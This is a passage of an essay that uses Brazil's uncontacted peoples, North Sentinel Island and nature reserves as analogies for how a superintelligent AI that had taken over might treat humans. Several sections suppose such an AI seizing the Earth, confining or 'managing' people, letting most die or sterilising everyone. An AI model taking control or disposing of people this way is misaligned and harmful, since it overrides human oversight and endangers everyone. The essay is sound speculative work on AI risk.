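The policy gave little protection where the guarding failed. Invaders cleared more than 21,000 hectares of the Ituna Itatá territory between 2008 and 2020, according to Brasil de Fato. Under President Jair Bolsonaro, officials conspired to hide evidence that isolated people lived there so that ranchers could have the land. Elsewhere, FUNAI's field team confirmed a new group in 2021 and recommended closing off the area, but Brasil de Fato found that it was still open five months later.

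The policy came too late for some peoples. In the Tanaru forest, in the state of Rondônia, FUNAI protected a single man. Settlers had probably killed the rest of his people by the mid-1990s. FUNAI tried several times to contact him, but he hid or fired arrows. After he wounded one of its agents in 2005, it stopped trying and just kept outsiders off about 8,000 hectares. Wallace (2018), in *Why Revealing Uncontacted Tribes May Help Save Them*, describes the debate over the government's decision to release footage of isolated people, including a glimpse of this man. In 2022 FUNAI found him dead in his hammock, with no sign of violence. Nobody learned his name or what language he spoke. The policy let him live for many years as he seemed to want, but he had none of his own people to live with.

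Survival International warns that more than 90 uncontacted groups could disappear within ten years if nobody stops the present threats. Logging threatens 64% of the groups, mining 41%, drug traffickers 32% and missionaries 16%. Survival International is a campaigning organisation, and the secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples told Mongabay that he couldn't endorse one of its claims (*Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples*, 2025). But few specialists doubt that the danger is serious.

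In November 2026, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, signed an agreement to mark the boundaries of about 982,000 hectares for the Apiaká people and their isolated neighbours, according to Revista Amazônia's *Funai assina acordo para demarcar no chão a TI Apiaká do Pontal* (2026). But FUNAI also faced a budget cut that year and had to adjust its hiring, and the heads of the protection fronts complained formally.

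### North Sentinel Island

India's policy toward the Sentinelese has been simpler, because they live alone on an island the size of Manhattan. India made North Sentinel a tribal reserve in 1956, but officials kept visiting with gifts, including coconuts, which the islanders sometimes took. In 1974 the islanders speared a doll and a pig that visitors had left on the beach, and shot a filmmaker in the thigh. Wallace's article dates the last formal attempt at contact to 1988, while Survival International says attempts continued until the late 1990s.

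Days after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, the Indian Coast Guard sent a helicopter to North Sentinel Island to see whether anyone had survived. A man on the beach aimed an arrow at it. The crew saw no sign that the wave had hurt anybody, and left. In 2006, the islanders killed two fishermen who had drifted ashore. In 2018, they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had returned after they drove him off with arrows. In 2025, Indian police arrested another American who had landed there briefly.

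The Sentinelese seem to have avoided the population collapse that followed colonisation on neighbouring islands. The Great Andamanese numbered almost 7,000 when the British colonised the islands in the 1850s and number about 50 today, while the Jangil died out completely.

The Sentinelese appear healthy from a distance, but nobody has counted them, so we don't know whether their numbers are rising or falling. India has to patrol the surrounding waters, but it gives up little by leaving the island alone. It has been less careful on Great Nicobar, where it has more to gain. Most of the Shompen people there also avoid outsiders, yet the government plans a huge development that includes an industrial port.

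### The case for controlled contact

In June 2015 the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in the journal *Science* that governments should stop leaving isolated peoples alone. As critics quoted it and ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes* summarised it, their case goes roughly like this:

1. Isolated groups already meet loggers, miners and hunters from time to time, and these meetings bring violence and disease.
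2. Governments have failed to keep the intruders out.
3. Small groups are fragile, because they may run out of marriage partners and a single epidemic could finish them.
4. Contact will therefore come sooner or later, and it will kill far fewer people if doctors are there from the start.
5. People would be unlikely to choose isolation if they knew that contact wouldn't lead to massacre or slavery.

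Walker and Hill wanted medical staff and interpreters to stay for more than a year, with plenty of food and medicine. In a later paper with Kesler, they added conditions that people often left out of the public debate. If a group is growing, they wrote, governments should leave it alone and monitor it by satellite. If it isn't growing, governments should make contact, but only if they can organise it well. If they can't, or if the group refuses contact, governments should protect the land better.

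Kim Hill had seen several first contacts himself. In 1978 missionaries and anthropologists gave antibiotics and food to a band of 25 Aché people in Paraguay, and only one died as a result of the contact. Nobody died from contact in another Aché group of 35, which a missionary family has cared for since 1979. But this success can be fragile. Missionaries looked after the Nahua, whom Hill calls the Yora, well for up to six months and then went on leave, and dozens of the Nahua died within a few weeks.

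Epidemics after contact have become less deadly over time. Walker and colleagues estimate that an epidemic after a contact in 1963 would have killed about 24% of a group in a year, compared with about 10% after a contact in 2015. Their evidence for recent years is thin, with only four epidemics since 2000. Surviving populations also recover quickly, typically growing by about 4% a year after the worst losses, according to *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*. At that rate, a people that had lost 80% of its members would return to its earlier size in about 41 years.

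The journalist David Hill thinks Walker and Kim Hill have misjudged where the danger comes from. He says only one of the last five sustained contacts with distinct groups in Peru might have been accidental. In the other four, missionaries, loggers or oil and gas companies had sought the groups out. Governments can prevent planned contact more easily than chance meetings, for example by not selling the right to drill for oil where these groups live.

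A rough calculation shows why the two sides can look at similar facts and disagree. Take a group of 100 people, and suppose that an uncontrolled contact would kill half of them, as it did the Nahua. If the chance of one is q each year, the expected deaths over 20 years are

50 × (1 − (1 − q)²⁰).

Five contacts in about 30 years, with some 20 groups in Peru still isolated, suggest that q is about 0.7%, which gives between six and seven deaths. A controlled contact would cause ten deaths if it went as Walker and colleagues predict for 2015, but only four if it went as well as the one with the Aché band. So the answer depends on how good the doctors are and how well the guards do their job. The calculation leaves out people whom intruders shoot without making lasting contact, so it understates the danger of isolation.

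Conrad Feather (2015), in *Isolated tribes*, doubts that doctors would stay in charge of any contact programme. He expects oil companies, loggers and governments to take over because they want the land's resources. The Peruvian government had already opened about a third of the Nahua's protected area to gas extraction. In the same issue of *Science*, John Bodley pointed out that contacted peoples might simply join the world's poor.

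Eighteen FUNAI specialists replied to the proposal in an open letter, which Griffin reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation in 2016. They wrote that nobody has complete control over a contact, and that many people had died when Brazil tried contact in the 1970s and 1980s. Ten Indigenous organisations from Brazil, Paraguay and Peru also rejected the proposal, in Survival International's *Open letter to U.S. anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert S. Walker*. One of the ten represents the Aché, whose contacts Kim Hill counts as successes.

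Walker and Hill are probably right that some small groups will die out if nothing changes. But a government that can't keep loggers out of a forest is unlikely to provide doctors there for years. By Walker and Hill's own conditions, such a government should guard the land better, as their critics also want.

### Do they choose to be alone?

The critics mainly object that outsiders have no right to decide. This assumes that isolated people have made a decision of their own, and some evidence suggests they have. They cross spears over paths, set traps, shout warnings and shoot. The Tanaru man turned down every approach for years, although accepting would have ended his solitude. Survival's director notes in Truthout's *Uncontacted Tribes Don't Need the "Protection" of Western Anthropologists* that some groups have tried contact and gone back into isolation, so they knew what they were refusing.

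Kim Hill attributes the same behaviour to fear. He told The Independent, in *Forced contact with Amazon people would be 'genocide', tribe warns*, that no group stays isolated because it thinks it's "cool" to have no contact with anybody else. The people he and his colleagues interviewed after contact all said they had stayed away mostly because they expected outsiders to kill or enslave them. They also wanted machetes and axes, and were curious about new ideas.

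But those interviews leave out everyone who died, and the survivors may have come to depend on the people interviewing them. Others have given the opposite answer. Wamaxuá Awá, whom outsiders first contacted in 2009, told Survival International that he had a good life in the forest and would advise any Awá still living there to stay. He was speaking to campaigners for isolation, so his answer isn't neutral evidence either.

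Both accounts could be true. Someone who stays indoors because there is a gunman in the street has chosen to stay in, but might go out if the gunman left. Some Brazilian anthropologists therefore prefer to call isolated peoples refugees in their own land. These peoples have good reason to be afraid. Many descend from people who escaped slavery during the rubber boom a century ago, and loggers and traffickers still shoot at some of them. Isolated peoples may not know that vaccines exist, but Walker and Hill can't promise them that contact would be safe.

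Nobody can find out what uncontacted peoples would choose with full information, because informing them would require contact. Asking them would change their situation, as Velleman's dinner invitation changes the recipient's, and could expose them to measles. Outsiders can only watch how people behave and leave them a way to approach. The Awá approached when they wanted yams, but people may also come because they are hungry or have been attacked. Survival International argues that contact after outsiders have ruined people's hunting grounds is no more voluntary than contact at gunpoint.

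Also, it is adults who choose to remain isolated. A child in an isolated village who dies of an infection that a clinic could cure never made that choice. Defenders of the policy can reply that, for now, the clinic's staff might bring a worse infection.

### What carries over to an AI

Brazil's record gives some support to Christiano's claim that humans would spend much more than a millionth of their resources on weaker beings. Eighty-eight of the country's uncontacted groups and their Indigenous neighbours live on 75 million hectares, nearly 9% of the country, that Brazil recognises at least partly as Indigenous land. But much of this land belongs to people who are in contact with other Brazilians and can vote and protest, so Brazil did not recognise it only out of kindness to uncontacted groups.

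This restraint also came late. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* estimates that about three quarters of the Indigenous societies in the Brazilian Amazon had already died out by then. The people who killed them, or let them die, belonged to the same species and had whatever kindness humans normally have. The policy changed only because of sertanistas who had watched people die and cared about it. A slightly kind AI might also do most of its damage before its kindness had much effect.

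FUNAI has to keep out loggers, ranchers, miners and sometimes other parts of its own government, with a few dozen bases in a forest larger than western Europe. A superintelligence without rivals could guard a border much better, but it might want the land for itself, which FUNAI doesn't. The Indian government guards North Sentinel, an island it has little use for, but plans to build a port on Great Nicobar. An AI that had just taken over would have a use for the Earth, so its position would be closer to India's on Great Nicobar.

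The comparison fails most clearly on disease. The best reason for staying away from isolated people is that visitors may infect and kill them. An AI could deliver a vaccine without infecting anyone, so it couldn't use FUNAI's main excuse for withholding medicine. It would have a similar excuse only if its ideas were as dangerous to human minds as Nesov fears.

Brazil's government also has to answer to a constitution, courts, journalists, campaigners and Indigenous organisations, yet its officials still hid evidence when a president wanted them to. In 2026 a court ordered the government and FUNAI to pay 10 million reais to the Tapayuna, whom officials had moved off their land decades earlier. Barros (2026) reports in *Justiça ordena demarcação de território indígena Tapayuna no MT* that the court also ordered a public apology and gave the government 24 months to mark out a territory for them,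 though higher courts must still confirm the ruling. People wronged by a superintelligence would have no court to go to unless the AI chose to obey one.

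## What do nature reserves show about sparing the weak?

Wild animals can't go to court either, and they have no votes or campaigners of their own. The land people set aside for them is therefore better evidence of how humans treat the weak when restrained only by their own attitudes. Many people who hope an AI will leave humanity alone also use nature reserves as a comparison. In *Humble Superintelligence* (January 2026), Schwitzgebel bases his nature-loving AI on the Daoist view, as he reads it, that the patterns of the world, including life and death, are valuable in themselves.

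Some people hope that an AI would spare humans the way humans preserve nature. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page of their book's supplement, that wanting to preserve nature looks like "another weird contingent drive" of humans, which an AI is unlikely to share. They may be right, but if an AI did come to feel about people as conservationists feel about wildlife, what people could expect would depend on how conservation works in practice.

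On paper, people have been generous. *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*, from the official database Protected Planet, shows that protected and conserved areas covered 18.45% of the world's land and inland waters and 10.03% of its seas in August 2026. In December 2022, governments agreed to raise both figures to 30% by 2030, but they are far behind. The International Union for Conservation of Nature's *World must act faster to protect 30% of the planet* put the figures at 17.6% and 8.4% in 2024, so to meet the target, governments would have to add new areas about six times as fast as they have since then. Still, 18% of the land is more than 180,000 times the millionth that Christiano and Soares argued about.

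### Rock and ice

Conservationists have long joked that governments protect "rock and ice", land that nobody would have cleared anyway. In *High and Far*, Joppa and Pfaff (2009) tested this in 147 countries. They divided each country into one-kilometre squares and checked whether a square's elevation, slope and distance from roads and cities helped predict whether it was in a reserve. If a country's reserves were typical of its land, none of these would help.

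Nature reserves tend to be on steep, remote land. They were on steeper land than average in 107 countries and on flatter land in 25. They were farther from roads in 108 countries and closer in 26, and the results for cities were almost the same. The pattern for elevation was weaker, with reserves on higher ground in 88 countries and on lower ground in 52. Reserves avoided good farmland in only 76 countries, compared with 56 where they didn't, and that difference could be chance. However, a later study, *Bias in protected-area location and its effects on long-term aspirations*, found that old and new reserves alike seem to be wherever they conflict least with farming. Neither group was concentrated in the places with the most threatened species.

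The strictest reserves, where the rules allow the least human activity, were on even higher, steeper and more remote land than the rest. Joppa and Pfaff suggest that countries may be trying harder where the threat is lower. National wildlife refuges in the United States, chosen partly for breeding birds, are an exception and tend to be on low, fertile land.

All this makes it hard to judge how much people care about wildlife by how much land they protect. Suppose one country will give up at most $100 a hectare for wildlife, and so protects the 18% of its land that is worth less than that. A second country might be willing to give up as much as $1,000 a hectare but have so much rich farmland that it protects only 5%. The first looks kinder because more of its land has little value. So the 18% figure doesn't show that humans devote anything like 18% of their resources to wild animals. They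 do give up some of their wealth, probably far more than a millionth of it, but that share must be much smaller than the share of land they protect.

An AI that cared slightly about people would probably spare what it had little use for, as people often do when they choose land for nature reserves. The Earth would matter little to an AI that owned a galaxy, but it would be among the most useful places available to an AI that had just taken over.

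Land that is worth little now can also become valuable. *Forests in protected areas worldwide face increased thermal pressure from urbanization* finds that between 1990 and 2018 cities moved closer to more than 95% of the reserves that existed in 1990, and that the average distance between urban areas and reserves shrank by more than a third. Governments may have set those places aside because they were remote, and many are now much less remote.

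### Does protection work?

Legally protecting land doesn't by itself keep people out. In *One-third of global protected land is under intense human pressure*, Jones, Venter and colleagues (2018) estimated that 6 million square kilometres of protected land were under such pressure. Pressure had grown in 55% of the areas that governments had protected before 1992, though it had grown least in large, strict reserves.

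More recent figures sound worse but measure different things. *Potential of different area-based governance mechanisms for achieving Global Biodiversity Framework goals* (Negret, Rincon-Parra and colleagues, 2026) found that 43% of reserves in the countries it compared had high human pressure on more than half of their land. That figure counts a small park beside a city as heavily as a huge one in the Arctic. *Mixed effectiveness of global protected areas in resisting habitat loss* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used satellite data on more than 160,000 reserves and found that 73% of them had lost habitat to farming, building or deforestation by 2019. But the losses covered only about 5.5% of all the protected land, with 4% lost in strict reserves and 8% in the others.

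A forest's survival inside a reserve also doesn't prove that the reserve saved it, since a forest on a remote mountainside might have survived anyway. Researchers account for this by comparing each protected spot with an unprotected one of similar elevation, slope and remoteness. Negret and colleagues did so for the Peruvian Amazon and found that reserves had prevented roughly half of the forest loss that would otherwise have occurred between 2005 and 2021. Mongabay's *Only 6.5% of global forests are adequately protected, study finds* (2021) reports a matched comparison across 63 countries. Reserves contained 15.7% of the world's forests, but the figure fell to 6.5% after the researchers adjusted for how well the reserves worked.

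Timothy Neal used a different method, which looks for a sudden change at a reserve's border. According to Down To Earth's *Study shows protected areas only 30% effective in combating deforestation*, he found that reserves were on average 30% effective at slowing deforestation. They were 56% effective in Malaysia and hardly effective in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Protection benefits animals as well as trees. Cristiano, Pillay and colleagues (2025), in *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions*, compared maps of where 483 mammal species lived in the 1970s and in 2015. On average, a species had disappeared from a third of its range. Species died out locally about half as often in places that were protected the whole time as in matched places that were never protected. Places that were protected later did worse than those protected from the start.

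Reserves do some good, though much less than their area on a map suggests. Many fail because governments can't stop poachers, farmers and loggers. A superintelligence probably could, but it might later change its mind, as governments often do. *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues, 2019) documents 3,749 cases between 1892 and 2018 in which governments weakened the rules in a reserve, shrank it or abolished it. These decisions removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Spain, and weakened it across three times that area. Of the cases with a known cause, 62% involved industrial projects such as mines, dams and plantations. In 1905, for example, the US Congress cut Yosemite National Park by 30% to make room for forestry and mining.

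Some of these decisions were good. Most of the American cases come from a single rule that lets Native American tribes gather plants in national parks. Governments later reversed 24% of the decisions, but a reversal doesn't bring back a forest that has been cut down. Other reserves fail without any decision. The University of Kent's *The hidden abandonment crisis affecting global conservation* describes projects that lose their funding and stop work but still appear in official totals.

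Over 30 years, 114 proposals to allow oil and gas development in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge failed, and then in 2017 Congress approved one. Protecting the refuge required every proposal to fail. If each had only a 1% chance of passing, the chance that all 115 would fail is 0.99¹¹⁵, or about 31%. A superintelligence could reconsider its treatment of humans more often in a day than Congress considered drilling in those 30 years. But the membership of Congress changes every two years, whereas a single AI might reach the same answer each time, in which case reconsidering adds little risk.

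### A bison and four bears

In 1983 a bison fell through the ice on the Yellowstone River. The philosopher Holmes Rolston recounts that park officials told people who wanted to rescue it to let nature take its course, and the bison died. The next year a grizzly bear and her three cubs were starving on an island in Yellowstone Lake after the ice they had crossed melted, and officials carried them to the mainland. Rolston thinks the officials were right both times. Grizzlies were a threatened species and bison in the park weren't, so the officials were saving the species more than the four bears.

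In most conservation, managers look after species, habitats and natural processes, and an individual animal matters mainly when its species can't spare it. By 1987 only 27 California condors remained, and biologists had captured all of them to breed in captivity. There are now more than 500, and many of the wild ones wear numbered wing tags. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years because their normal behavior was driving out the rarer spotted owl.

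There are more than 8 billion humans, so under a conservationist AI most people would be in the bison's position, although those who hope for such an AI probably imagine themselves as the bears. Conservation biologists have an old rule of thumb that a species needs about 500 breeding individuals to keep its genetic variety in the long run, which in practice often means several thousand animals. By that standard, an AI that kept 5,000 people, fewer than one in a million, and let everyone else die would have saved humanity. The measure that Cristiano and colleagues use for mammals has the same limitation, because a species counts as surviving in a square of about 100 square kilometres if any of its members still live there.

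Schwitzgebel's Daoist AI wouldn't shoot owls or tag condors, but it shares the park officials' attitude to the bison. If it values the pattern of life and death, then a death is part of what it values, even if the person dying desperately wants to live. The commenter feared that such an AI would feel free to "manage" people as the condors were managed. Schwitzgebel's version avoids that only by being willing to let people die, as the officials did with the bison.

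### Should people leave wild animals alone?

Many people think they must feed a pet but needn't feed a fox. Clare Palmer calls this the laissez-faire intuition and defends a version of it in *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010). One of her examples is a river crossing in Kenya in 2007, where about 10,000 wildebeest drowned and hardly anyone thought the people watching should have saved them. The public was much angrier about a group of neglected horses in England, although far fewer died. Palmer thinks this reaction makes sense because owners make horses dependent on them and so owe them care. Nobody made the wildebeest dependent on humans, so in her view people only have a duty not to harm them.

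The Oostvaardersplassen, a Dutch reserve, shows where Palmer's view differs from plain non-interference. Its managers brought in cattle, horses and deer, fenced them in, and left them to find their own food. In the winter of 2017–18 more than 3,000 of the animals died, most of them shot by rangers who judged they wouldn't live until spring. Protesters threw hay over the fence. On Palmer's view the protesters had a good case, because the fence had kept the animals from looking for food elsewhere. An AI that confined people to the Earth, or took over their economy until they forgot how to run it, would have obligations to them for the same reason.

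The hardest case for Palmer is a stranger. If duties to help come from past dealings, a passer-by who has never met the child drowning in Singer's pond seems to owe her nothing. One can reply that two humans are hardly ever complete strangers, since they usually share a state, an economy or at least a market. Those ties may give the passer-by a duty to save the child, but a superintelligence that had left people alone from the first day would have had no dealings with them that could create such a duty.

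In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka propose stronger protection for wild animals by treating them as sovereign communities, a little like foreign nations. They argue that humans should not govern wild animals, which mostly avoid people and can look after themselves. Sovereignty also gives the animals a right to their territory. People may not take a forest just because they have found a use for it, and they must limit the damage their roads and pollution do to the animals' land. People may give limited help that leaves the animals in charge of their own lives, such as stopping a meteor from hitting a wilderness.

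Sovereignty would be far better than a reserve for humans living beside an AI, because a sovereign keeps its territory even when a neighbour would profit from taking it, while a reserve lasts only as long as its owner has little use for the land. The theory's weakness is that animals may not govern themselves. Oscar Horta objects that a human state in which nearly every child died soon after birth would be a failed state, and that outsiders would feel obliged to step in. Donaldson and Kymlicka don't count predation and hunger as failures because they regard them as conditions to which wild communities have adapted, though this is hard to accept on behalf of the animals that starve.

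Horta himself thinks people should help wild animals whenever they can do so without making things worse. His argument rests on how most animals reproduce. A pair of cod may produce 2 million eggs. If the population stays the same size, on average only two of those survive to replace their parents. Many of the rest die as eggs and feel nothing, but even if only a small fraction ever became able to suffer, there would be many short, painful lives for each long one. Horta concludes that suffering probably outweighs happiness in nature. He thinks that anyone who would rescue a human from starvation or parasites needs a reason other than species for not rescuing an animal.

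People already help some wild animals on a large scale. European governments have dropped vaccine baits for foxes since the late 1970s and eliminated rabies from much of the continent, though they did it mainly to protect people and livestock. The usual objection to going further is that nobody understands ecosystems well enough. Deer saved from wolves, for example, may multiply until they starve. Horta answers that this uncertainty is a reason for research and small trials, and that nobody would accept it as a reason never to help humans.

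Ignorance would be a much weaker excuse for a superintelligence. But Horta's reasoning would be dangerous if something that powerful acted on it. If most wild lives are bad, preventing them would be better than preserving them, and an AI that reached the same view about people might sterilise everyone, like D'Alessandro's harm-avoiding AI. It would have to be badly wrong about human lives to do so. About 96% of children now reach their fifth birthday, and most people are glad to be alive, though many would still want help with whatever is killing them.

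### What people can do and deer can't

Most of the debate about wild animals arises because nobody can ask an animal, such as a cod, whether its life is worth living. Palmer, Donaldson and Kymlicka, and Horta all have to guess what is good for animals. An AI could ask people what is good for them, and different people could give different answers.

This is also a problem for Schwitzgebel's proposal, because he wants a superintelligence to seek the support of others before it acts. A nature lover never has to seek the support of deer, but an AI that consulted people would hear from the parents of sick children, and few of them would agree that it shouldn't intervene.

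Grace (2023) thinks language changes the comparison between humans and weaker creatures. People often say that an AI wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. She calculates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 of food a day, less than a human cleaner would charge, but people don't hire ants because they can't explain the job to them. Nor can they tell ants that they'll get honey in the garden if they leave the kitchen and poison if they stay. An AI could tell people where it meant to build and ask them to move. Grace admits that humans might eventually have no skills an AI needed, but people who can move when asked are still easier to spare than ants.

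In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer is less hopeful about talking across such a gap. He imagines humans who serve the interests of ants. In one story, they may take only actions that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use a fungicide, so many colonies die. In another, the ants' way of life is sacred. Humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it but may not alter an anthill, even though the ants might have liked to live on other planets. Similarly, a superintelligence would have options that people couldn't understand well enough to accept or refuse.

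But Conitzer is writing about getting an AI to do what people want, and asking to be left alone takes fewer concepts. People can say "don't take our sunlight" without understanding what the AI would do with it. They might need far more advanced concepts to notice the AI interfering with them in other ways.

Unlike wolves, people can also make agreements. A farmer needs a fence to keep wolves away from sheep, but people could promise to stay out of an AI's territory and let it check that they had. In return, they could ask the AI to promise to respect a border around their own. If they could hold the AI to that promise, they would have something closer to Donaldson and Kymlicka's sovereignty than to a park.

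Humans are harder to leave alone than deer because they could build a rival superintelligence. Deer will never build anything that could replace the rangers, so the rangers can ignore them for most of the year. The ability to build a rival gives humans something to bargain with while an AI is still weak, but once the AI is stronger, it mainly makes them a threat. Animals that people consider a threat have rarely done well, even inside reserves. Yellowstone's own rangers helped kill off the park's wolves by 1926 because the wolves ate the elk. In 1995 and 1996 the government brought in 31 wolves from Canada and fitted them with radio collars so that biologists could track them.
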